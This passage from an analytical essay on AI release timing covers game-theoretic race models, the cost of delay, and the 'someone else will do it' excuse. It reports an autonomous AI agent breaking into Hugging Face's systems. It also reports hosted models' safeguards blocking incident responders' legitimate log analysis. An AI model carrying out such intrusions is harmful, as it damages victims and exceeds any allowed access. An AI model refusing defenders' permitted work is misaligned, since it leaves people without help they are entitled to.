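| Defenders' average time | Attackers need 3 months | Attackers need 5 months | Attackers need 13 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two months | 59% | 70% | 83% |
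| Five months | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| One year | 18% | 23% | 30% |

If attackers need five months, early access is worth about 46 with the fastest defenders, 19 with the middle group and −5 with the slowest. A company like Mozilla might be in the fastest group, and a project with two overworked volunteers in the slowest.

The result also depends on how much of the exposed software the selected defenders look after. If fast defenders cover only half of it, the value falls from 46 to 8. In June 2026, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The number of organisations understates the coverage, though, because Anthropic chose ones that many others rely on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major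 attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Admitting more defenders improves coverage but also gives attackers more ways in. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its access during the window. The chance that at least one partner does so is about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200. Neither *The Oracle's Gambit* nor Commey's model includes this risk. Partners use Mythos Preview through hosted services, so an intruder in a partner's systems could misuse the model but not simply copy its weights, and Anthropic could cut off the access.

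### When safeguards hold back defenders

Safeguards can stop defenders from using a model that is already on sale. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with models hosted by commercial providers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish the responders from an attacker.

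The responders then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. It did in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave the company. Attackers' use of a rival's open-weight model counts against delaying a release, but in this case such a model helped the defenders.

Commey recounts that OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion. The attacking agent therefore did not face restrictions that held up the defenders. This was a single incident, and nobody has published figures on how often safeguards block defensive work or how quickly providers can lift them. Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own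 machines before an attack.

Providers can also make exceptions for defenders they have checked. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer blocks, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of the programme's three tiers.

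## Whether expecting a race brings the race about

A company that releases a model because it expects a rival to release a comparable one soon anyway usually bases that forecast on how quickly rivals have matched one another in the past. Most of that record comes from years in which the leading developers released their models as soon as they could. The company needs to know how rivals would behave if it waited, but the record mostly shows how they behave during a race.

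The objection to taking competitors into account is that forecasts of a race may be accurate only because companies act on them. Suppose two companies each release a model because they expect the other to release soon. Both forecasts come true, but neither company finds out whether the other would have waited.

### How much the rival's reaction matters

In terms of the general formula, the record gives a company an estimate of q-release, and the company then uses the same number for q-wait. Suppose that s and q-release are both 0.9 in the numerical example. If the rival takes no notice of the company's decision, q-wait is also 0.9 and waiting is worth about −15. If the rival responds to a delay by holding back too, so that q-wait falls to 0.5, the value of waiting is

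100 × [0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5)] − 30 = 18

Waiting breaks even when q-wait is about 0.72, so the rival has to become only a fifth less likely to release.

But the rival may treat the delay as a chance to take the lead. If q-wait rises to 0.95, waiting is worth about −19. A company that considers only these two reactions possible should wait if it is more than about 51% sure the rival will hold back.

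The replacement share determines how much this uncertainty matters. The table gives the value of waiting when q-release is 0.9:

| Rival's reaction to a delay | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 | s = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back (q-wait = 0.5) | 18 | 50 | 90 |
| Takes no notice (q-wait = 0.9) | −15 | 14 | 50 |
| Takes advantage (q-wait = 0.95) | −19 | 10 | 45 |

The rival's reaction changes the decision only in the first column. For harms that mostly add up, such as many accidents, the company should wait even if it expects the rival to take advantage of the delay. The objection therefore matters most for misuse.

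Some evidence suggests that competitors react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more inclined to develop unsafely when they fell behind. Since a release puts rivals behind, this suggests that q-release is higher than q-wait. Zhang and colleagues also thought that Anthropic timed its releases partly in response to its rivals' releases. But if the flaw would go on doing harm for a year, a rival launching a finished model a week early barely changes q.

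### When both companies face the same choice

The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose that both companies have the numbers in the example, that s is 0.9, and that each decides without knowing what the other will do. If the rival releases now, q is 1. If it waits, q is 0.2, the chance that its tests miss the flaw. Each company counts all the harm from both models as a loss, along with its own cost of delay. Its expected loss is then:

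| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company releases now | 110 | 102 |
| Company waits | 132 | 66 |

Each company does better to release if its rival releases and to wait if its rival waits. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices that neither company would want to change on its own. Both companies prefer the equilibrium in which they both wait, but a company should wait only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 38%. If both companies think the chance is lower than that, both will release and lose 110 each.

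The example is a little hard on waiting, because a company loses less of its position in the market if the rival waits too.

If the cost of delay, C, rises to 70, a company loses 102 by releasing while its rival waits and 106 by waiting too. Releasing is then better whatever the rival does, so the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and more optimistic forecasts would not lead them to wait. If C is below 8, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do only when C is between 8 and about 66.

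These limits assume that companies count all the harm. If a company counts less than about 46% of it, because most of the victims can't sue and aren't its customers, it does better by releasing even if its rival waits. Such a company would release even without a race, though it may blame the race for its decision.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Two AI executives have suggested that their companies would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

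In another session, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

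Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma. But someone who would pause if everyone else did is in an assurance game, where the difficulty is becoming confident enough that the others will pause too.

The statements are weak evidence, because promising to pause if every country joins in requires nothing of the speaker while that remains unlikely. Sources also disagree about who made one of them. Transformer attributes to Amodei the remark that a slower pace would be "better for the world", but the World Economic Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis. Amodei's answer is more informative about q-wait. He expected restraint from one rival but not from another, so he would need a separate estimate for each.

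### Stopping only if the rival stops

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when firms that would stop together actually do so. In its model, stopping is permanent, and a firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. Until both firms stop, a disaster may end their profits forever, and the risk depends only on the more advanced technology.

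A firm whose rival has stopped weighs how fast further development would raise its profits against how likely it is to destroy them. In one of the paper's numerical cases, if the unit of time is a year, development raises profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and disaster strikes at a rate of 1 a year. Another month of development would then raise profits by about 4% but carry an 8% chance of losing them all, so the firm should stop.

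If the rival has not stopped, the firm cannot remove the danger by stopping, because the rival's technology continues to advance. It would give up its own growth and still face the disaster. In the same case, the rival's development lowers the firm's profits at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. The formulas then give the following values for a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current annual profits:

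| | Rival never stops | Rival stops now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm never stops | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Firm stops now | 0.74 | 10 |

This is another assurance game, with much more at stake than in the example of the two AI companies. If the disaster rate were only 0.3 a year, continuing for another month would carry a 2.5% chance of disaster, which is less than the 4% growth in profits. The firm would then continue even if its rival had stopped. So firms race regardless of what their rivals do when the risk is low, but only if they expect their rivals to race when it is high.

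### How far competition pushes the firms

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they don't race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium, the firms go no further than the point at which one would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The firms go at least as far as a lone firm would.

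The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends on the kind of competition. In one example, better technology lowers a firm's production costs. The floor is 0.511 and the ceiling 0.588, so competing firms develop the technology at most 15% further than a lone firm would. In another example, where the firm with the better technology gets a larger market share, the paper's formulas give a floor of about 1.9 and a ceiling of about 3.5 for one set of its parameters. Firms go further when a small lead wins many customers, as it seems to among software developers on OpenRouter.

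This result partly weakens the objection. When firms can see and respond to each other's decisions, pessimism alone can't keep a race going beyond the ceiling, because one firm can end it by stopping first. The same is true of the two AI companies if the second sees the first's choice before making its own. If the first company waits, the second loses 66 by waiting and 102 by releasing, so it waits too.

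Release delays are fairly easy to observe, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. A company that is waiting can also release as soon as its rival does. But it can't see whether the rival is about to launch, and a few days' warning may be too little to protect its market position.

### What happens when detection is slow

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that when a firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, one possible equilibrium is for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Each firm keeps racing because it expects that, if it stopped, its rival would notice too late for stopping to help.

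In the numerical case, this happens only if the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice. With a 15-year average, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster, but stopping first is already as good as racing forever because the firm gains so much if its rival follows. For stopping first to be worthwhile, the rival must notice sooner when development is more profitable or firms are less patient, and can notice later when the technology is more dangerous.

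Even with fast detection, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so that it can gain a small lead before stopping too. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling for a while. Under some further assumptions, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay, so better monitoring reduces it.

### How much trust is needed

The firms face a harder problem if each suspects that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. When trust is low, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, two willing firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if it believes its rival would otherwise keep waiting for it.

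In the numerical case, if it takes four years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the middle zone covers firms that put the chance of having a willing rival between about 7% and 30%. These percentages are low because stopping together is worth much more than racing. The AI company in the earlier example had to be 51% sure that its rival was willing, since it had less to gain from stopping together.

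One might expect faster detection always to help, but in this model it can first do damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can agree to stop on a certain date, but each can also break the agreement and continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. The table gives the value of each plan, calculated from the paper's formulas:

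| Average time to notice a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Continue until there is proof | Stop first, with no agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| One year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Six months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

If both firms race forever, each gets 1.18. When detection takes four years, keeping the agreement is better than waiting for proof, because a firm that waits will probably suffer a disaster before the proof arrives. When detection takes one year, waiting becomes more attractive, so each firm leaves it to the other to stop first, neither does, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever only when detection takes about six months.

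Even then, two willing firms might keep racing. The model implies only that their chance of racing forever is at most 90%. If the odds that a rival is willing were twice as high, the limit would be 23%.

A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement between AI companies less stable. The companies could guard against this by agreeing that each will act on a set date and by penalizing any company that waits for proof. The paper doesn't model such penalties, but they would counteract the temptation that breaks the agreement in the second row.

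### Slowing down instead of stopping

In September 2026, as AI leaders were calling for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can slow down and speed up again, as real companies can. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, below the firms' top speed, and the danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms are "racing" when they develop at top speed and "pacing" when they keep level with safety research.

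In one of the paper's cases, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own racing adds 2 to its profit growth rate, and its rival's racing subtracts 1. If both firms slow to half speed, each loses 1 from its own growth but regains 0.5 because its rival does it less damage, so pacing together lowers each firm's growth rate by 0.5. A firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing loses the full 1.

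These two costs define three regions. The paper measures the danger of racing by the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

In general, if safety research moves at a fraction g of top speed, and a firm's profits grow at rate α from its own racing and shrink at rate β from its rival's racing, the boundaries are (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α.

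The paper illustrates the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. It can race, or pace while the rival catches up. Racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of the firm's initial profits. Pacing is worth 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing after catching up, and about 0.370, by the paper's formulas, if the rival then paces too. Slowing down is therefore the better choice if the firm sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will also pace.

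Expecting a race can also help prevent one. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The effect of expecting a race therefore depends on whether a firm expects its rival to race regardless or only if the firm races first.

Faster safety research favours pacing because firms can then develop more quickly without getting ahead of it. If the hazard is constant and safety research speeds up from 0.5 to 0.8 of top speed, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.9 would then be well inside the region where racing is no longer stable. But restraint is easier to begin early, because once safety research has fallen far behind, the leading firm may prefer to keep racing. Waiting for it to catch up would take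 too long, and the danger would continue throughout.

### Hidden progress

Companies use models internally before releasing them, which can hide their progress from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating.

When the hazard is too low, pacing is never stable, whatever the lag. When it is high enough, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because cheating isn't worth the danger. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the other numbers as before, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Transparency therefore matters most when companies consider the danger moderate, which may also be when they see least reason to accept outside inspection.

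The paper suggests that an independent evaluator, such as the research group METR, could work inside companies and track their internal progress, which would shorten the period in which a company could cheat. An evaluator could also confirm that a company has a finished model and is holding it back. Without such confirmation, rivals may suspect that the model isn't ready and see no restraint to reciprocate.

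### When knowing more about rivals increases the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, using an older, much-cited model. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its ability minus its level of care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe.

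The model covers three situations, in which teams know nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. In an example with two teams, each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and each considers losing to the other as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 0 if they know nobody's ability, a third if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. In this case, the better chance of winning isn't worth the extra danger, so it stays fully careful. But learning how close they are makes closely matched teams less careful. A team that knows it leads by only 0.3, for example, has to lower its care to 0.3 to be sure of winning, which makes disaster 70% likely. A team with a lead of 1 or more can be completely careful and still win.

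In this model, having no information about ability is never more dangerous than having some, but public information can be safer than private information when teams are less hostile and ability matters less. For example, suppose abilities range only from 0 to 0.5, and losing to the other team is half as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% if teams don't know even their own ability, 78% if they know only their own, and 67% if they know everyone's.

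The two models differ mainly in whether competitors can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of care once, so a team that learns its rival is close can use that information only to try to win. It can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or punish the rival for cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so they can use the same kind of information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when teams need an agreement.

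What AI companies disclose, and when, probably matters. If a company announces during a close contest that it is a week behind, its rival may cut its own tests short. If the company shows that it is holding back a finished model, it gives the rival a reason to hold back too. But proof that the model is finished also shows how far along the company is. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by confirming the delay without publishing the model's scores.

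### Where the objection holds

The objection is right when both racing and restraint are stable. A company then can't justify releasing early just by pointing out that everyone is racing, because the same companies might all wait if they expected one another to. It needs reason to think its rivals would release even if it held back. In the numerical example, both racing and restraint are stable as long as companies take most of the harm into account.

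The objection fails when a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, either because the danger is low compared with the profits or because companies ignore most of the harm to others. Changing their expectations would then have little effect, but regulation or liability for damage could change their incentives.

Even when the objection holds, a company shouldn't necessarily wait alone, because if the rival will release, waiting makes matters worse by the company's own reckoning. The company should instead try to find out q-wait, and lower it if it can. One way is to wait conditionally. Suppose C builds up evenly over a six-week delay, and after two weeks the company can tell whether its rival is holding back or taking advantage. If the rival is taking advantage, the company releases at once, having lost about 10 instead of 19. It then needs to be only about 37% sure at the start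 that its rival will hold back, compared with 51% if it had to commit to the full six weeks.

Restraint is harder with more rivals. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of matching a delay, all five would match it only about a third of the time. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their ceiling still applies with more firms if each can see the others stop, but they work out their results on trust for two firms. In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%, even when no team knows its own ability or the others'.

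A single developer that ignores the others can undo much of what they achieve by waiting. Suppose that a delay by the company would lower its leading rival's chance of releasing an unfixed model from 0.9 to 0.5, but that an independent open-weight developer has a 0.45 chance of releasing one whatever the others do. The 0.45 is the earlier estimate for three months with an average wait of five months. The chance that at least one of them releases is then 0.945 if the company releases now and 0.725 if it waits, and the value of waiting is almost zero. Without the open-weight developer, it was 18. Amodei makes roughly this point about China, but it applies to any developer that doesn't respond to what the others do.

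Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers mention that the players could be countries instead of firms. But governments pursue more than profit, and may fear what a rival state would do with a lead. The models don't include a company that would like to slow down but whose government wants it to stay ahead.

The models also deal more with developing a technology than with releasing it. In both models, the danger depends only on the leading firm, so a firm that holds back while its rival goes ahead does not reduce the danger. This resembles a replacement share of 1, so the results are less relevant to harms that accumulate.

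In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger also ends when both firms stop, which would not be true of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The paper sketches a variant in which the risk remains after development stops. A firm whose rival has also stopped then compares the growth in its profits with

increase in risk / (discount rate + existing risk)

Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 a year, and another year of development would raise the disaster rate by 0.1. If the existing disaster rate is 0.1, the firm stops developing once its profit growth falls below 0.5 a year. If the existing rate is 0.9, it continues until growth falls below 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect, so they care less about adding to the risk. This would make restraint easier to agree on before dangerous models are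 in circulation than afterwards.

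## Whether the argument serves the firm that makes it

Companies that cite their competitors as a reason to release usually earn money by releasing. Critics raise three separate objections to the companies' argument. A firm may count its own losses as losses to society. It may overestimate how likely a rival is to release, and how much of the harm from its own model the rival's would cause anyway. Even if its estimates are right, the fact that a rival would release a similar model may not excuse the firm for releasing its own.

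### Whose loss is the cost of delay?

The cost of delay, C, can be much higher for a firm than for society, because much of what the firm loses by waiting goes to its rivals. Suppose a delay costs the firm 60 units of profit, of which 45 go to competitors and 15 go to nobody. The 45 units are no loss to society as a whole. On the other hand, users who go without the model lose 15 units of benefit, which the firm leaves out. With s = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the delay averts 80 × 0.55 = 44 units of harm, and the two accounts look like this:

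| | Society | The firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit that goes to rivals | 0 | 45 |
| Profit that nobody earns | 15 | 15 |
| Benefits that users lose | 15 | 0 |
| Cost of delay | 30 | 60 |
| Harm averted | 44 | 44 |
| Value of waiting | 14 | −16 |

The firm can therefore estimate p, L, d, s and q perfectly and still reach the wrong answer for everyone else.

A firm may also count only part of the harm. Commey represents a private laboratory's aim as its profit minus the share of the harm it treats as its own loss. Even if C were only 30, a firm would have to count more than 68% of the 44 units for waiting to seem worthwhile. If C were 60, it would prefer to release even if it counted all 44.

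Companies seldom cite competitive disadvantage as a reason for comparing risks with competitors. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the published safety frameworks did so explicitly, although safeguards take time and money.

A firm can reply that its position matters to society too. If its customers would move to a rival with weaker protections, some of the 45 units are a social loss. In the example, releasing becomes better for society once about a third of those units count as social losses. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic makes a version of it when it warns that the least careful developers would set the pace. But two firms competing for the same customers can't both be right, since each gains the customers the other loses. Each will probably consider itself the more careful of the two, so someone else has to compare their safeguards.

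### When holding back is profitable

Private interest can also favour too much restriction. A company that keeps a model under its control protects its subscription revenue, its hold on users and the data they generate. Commey points out that the company gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. If it ignores what defenders without access lose, it may restrict the model for longer than society would want.

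Suppose a company limits its model to a few large customers who pay well. The company loses only 20 units of value from the restriction, but society loses 60, mostly because small organisations can't use the model to protect themselves. If the restriction prevents 44 units of harm, the company sees a net gain of 24, while society has a net loss of 16.

Publishing a model's weights can also be profitable. It may attract developers, establish a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product, while the victims of misuse bear the harm. A cloud provider can profit whether or not the weights are published. Judging whether a company's argument is self-serving therefore requires knowing what it sells. A warning about open weights is more persuasive from a company that would gain by publishing them than from one that sells access to a closed model.

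### How a small bias changes the answer

Suppose the true value of s × q is 0.5. Waiting is then worth 80 × (1 − 0.5) − 30 = 10. If the firm estimates s × q at 0.7, it calculates that waiting is worth 80 × (1 − 0.7) − 30 = −6, so it releases the model.

The firm can greatly overestimate the product of s and q by exaggerating each one slightly. If both are 0.71, their product is about 0.5, but if the firm estimates both at 0.84, it gets about 0.7. Since companies have to guess at their rivals' unreleased models and hidden safeguards, a bias of 0.13 in each estimate would be hard to notice.

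An experiment on consumers offers some indirect evidence of such a bias. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products with high carbon emissions and more expensive ones with lower emissions, such as a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. For a randomly chosen fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one of their choices, either paying them the price difference or donating to a project that cuts emissions.

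Some participants first read the "replacement excuse" that someone else might take the flight if they didn't. Reading it raised the share who chose to fly by 5.5 percentage points and participants' estimate of how many others would fly by 3.7 points. The evidence for both effects was weaker for T-shirts, and there was no clear effect for apples.

Another excuse was that the seat might stay empty if the participant didn't fly, which suggests that other people are not eager to take it. Yet participants who read this excuse raised their estimate of how many others would fly by 6 points. Danzer and Holzmann had expected the opposite, and suggest that people may have adjusted their beliefs to make their own choice more acceptable. Across the whole sample, participants thought 53% would choose the flight, but only 35% did.

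These are preliminary results about small purchases, and a company's forecasting team may be more careful than a shopper. The experiment can't show how large a company's bias would be, but it suggests the direction. People with an excuse to act selfishly expected more selfishness from others, and a company with the same tendency would overestimate q.

### Checking an interested forecast

A firm that benefits from its own forecast may still be right, so its motive is a reason to check its numbers. If outsiders knew that the firm inflated s × q by 40%, they could correct for it. A reported 0.7 would become 0.5, which is below the break-even point of 0.625 and reverses the decision to release. But a reported 0.9 would become 0.64, and releasing would remain marginally better.

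Readers can check the company's q against an outside estimate. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Treated as average waits, these lags give a q of 0.35 to 0.53 over three months. A q of 0.9 over the same period implies an average wait of only 1.3 months, so a company that claims it should explain what it knows that AISI doesn't. Closed rivals tend to arrive sooner, which may justify the higher figure. Commey cautions that the lag between release dates is not the time attackers need to obtain and use a substitute.

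Publishing the reasoning is another check, because it would make it harder for a company to adjust its assumptions after choosing its answer. Commey recommends a release memorandum that states the period considered and the groups affected, estimates each group's chance of access with and without a release, and gives the evidence. It should also list in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign model weights, a sharp fall in running costs, or a failure to deliver promised protections.

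Outsiders can also score the forecasts later. Suppose a company repeatedly puts q at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5. After five forecasts, there is an even chance that two or fewer of the predicted rival releases will have happened on time. If the company's figure were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of so few. Even five forecasts can therefore expose a large bias, provided that the company says beforehand what counts as a comparable model and lets someone else judge.

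Scoring works less well for the rest of the calculation. If the company releases, nobody learns what its rival would have done if the company had waited, and the rival may release partly in response. The replacement share is even harder to score because it concerns attacks and accidents that would have happened in a scenario nobody observes.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if the firm has counted everyone's losses and its estimates are sound, it may still face the objection that replaceability is no excuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the research shouldn't happen but says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he refused.

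Glover is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. If taking the job really makes no difference once every effect is included, he accepts that it isn't wrong. But he thinks people usually leave some effects out. By refusing, the scientist could do something more useful elsewhere, lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly to obstruct the research, years of deception may damage his character. Even so, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept.

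Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals." For example, when people stop buying a falling currency, confidence drops and more people stop buying it. He admits that nobody can say exactly where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so might make it easier for the next company to do the same. An estimate of the effects on only the company's own users would leave this out.

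Glover also discusses the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They later develop scruples, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total, which is one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay.

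The principle applies to harms that come in degrees, but not to harms with a sharp threshold. In an election, for example, one more vote changes nothing once a candidate has enough to win. Accidents come in degrees, because each company's flawed model injures additional people. With misuse, another unguarded model may add no harm if attackers need only one and already have it. The moral question therefore depends on much the same facts as the replacement share.

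A common reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone acted as he does. Glover rejects this test. If the description of the scientist's situation is complete, it includes the fact that others will take the job if he doesn't, and the test gives the same answer he reached without it. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed by a neighbour that kept its weapons.

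### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, tells a similar story to reach a different conclusion. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't easily find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George turns the job down, it will go to a keener man who will push the research along faster.

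If only the results count, George should obviously take the job. Bernard Williams thinks this leaves out George's integrity. George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't responsible for what the other chemist does, and a theory that requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever that would produce better results treats him as a mere channel for producing them.

Glover answers that people can reject some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone horrified by experiments on animals may decide, after thinking about medical research, that their first reaction went too far. He also suspects that avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing can be selfish when other people suffer as a result. He recalls a story in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about an old woman whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. When other sinners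 grab her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks, and she falls back in.

Even someone who agrees with Glover about George should hesitate to apply the case to AI companies. The laboratory has only one post, so by accepting it George keeps out the keener chemist and reduces the harm. A company that releases a flawed model doesn't keep its rival's model off the market, though it may win some customers who would otherwise have used something worse. Its release usually adds to the harm or, at best, makes no difference. To justify releasing, the company has to point to the model's benefits.

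### Harms that people cause together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man made a difference to whether the victim died, but it seems absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit used the example to argue that morality must consider what people do together as well as each act separately.

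Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took this back. He had come to think that consequentialists never need to appeal to the effects of a group's acts. What someone ought to do in practice depends on the expected results of their own options, given their evidence, including evidence about what others will do. In his illustration, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine for certain. The rescuers should close the third, even though closing one of the other two would save all ten.

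The same reasoning undermines the excuse when, for example, two companies' models share a flaw that attackers can exploit through either one. The loss is 1000 unless both companies fix the flaw, and a fix costs 30. A company should therefore fix its model if there is more than a 3% chance that the other will too. It is excused only if it is almost certain that its own fix would be useless.

If both companies are certain, and right, the excuse is harder to dismiss. Parfit suggests a consequentialist could say that each of two people acted rightly, given what the other did, but that together they acted wrongly. He adds that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each is blameless, nobody is to blame. Many people will find this hard to accept when the companies could have talked to each other.

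### Liability when no one firm made the difference

Courts have faced a related problem in asbestos cases. A worker with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, may have breathed in fibres at several workplaces. Often nobody can prove which exposure led to the disease, so each employer can say that the worker might have fallen ill even if that employer had taken precautions. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that careless employers were liable anyway because each had materially increased the risk.

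In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that people exposed to asbestos from several sources need not prove that they would have stayed healthy without a particular company's product. They must still prove that the product was a substantial factor in the disease, and the family lost because it couldn't prove this.

Such rules can change what a firm does, as well as who pays afterwards. Suppose courts make a company pay only when its own fix would have prevented the harm. Each of the two companies with the shared flaw can then argue that the other's model would have caused the harm anyway, so neither pays, and neither has a financial reason to spend 30 on the fix. If courts instead divide the loss of 1000 equally between all companies that left the flaw in place, each owes 500. A company avoids that bill by fixing its own model, even if the other does nothing,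 so both have a reason to fix the flaw, and the harm doesn't occur.

Courts might not extend the asbestos rules to AI, particularly where a criminal's deliberate act comes between the release and the harm. An injured person would also have to show which models the attacker could have used.

Social norms might also limit the replacement excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports experiments in which people did not use the excuse when a norm clearly classed the selfish act as immoral, but acted more selfishly when there was no such norm and someone else could step in. The published version, by Bartling and Özdemir (2023), is more cautious, calling the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. However, Danzer and Holzmann summarise *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, as finding that moral restraint in an experimental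 market collapsed completely once others could step in, even though participants agreed that such behaviour was wrong. A public commitment to careful release may therefore do little by itself if competitors are ready to take the business.

### The claim that AI is inevitable

The broadest form of the replaceability argument concerns the technology as a whole. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its invention was probably inevitable once people had transistors. He wrote that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

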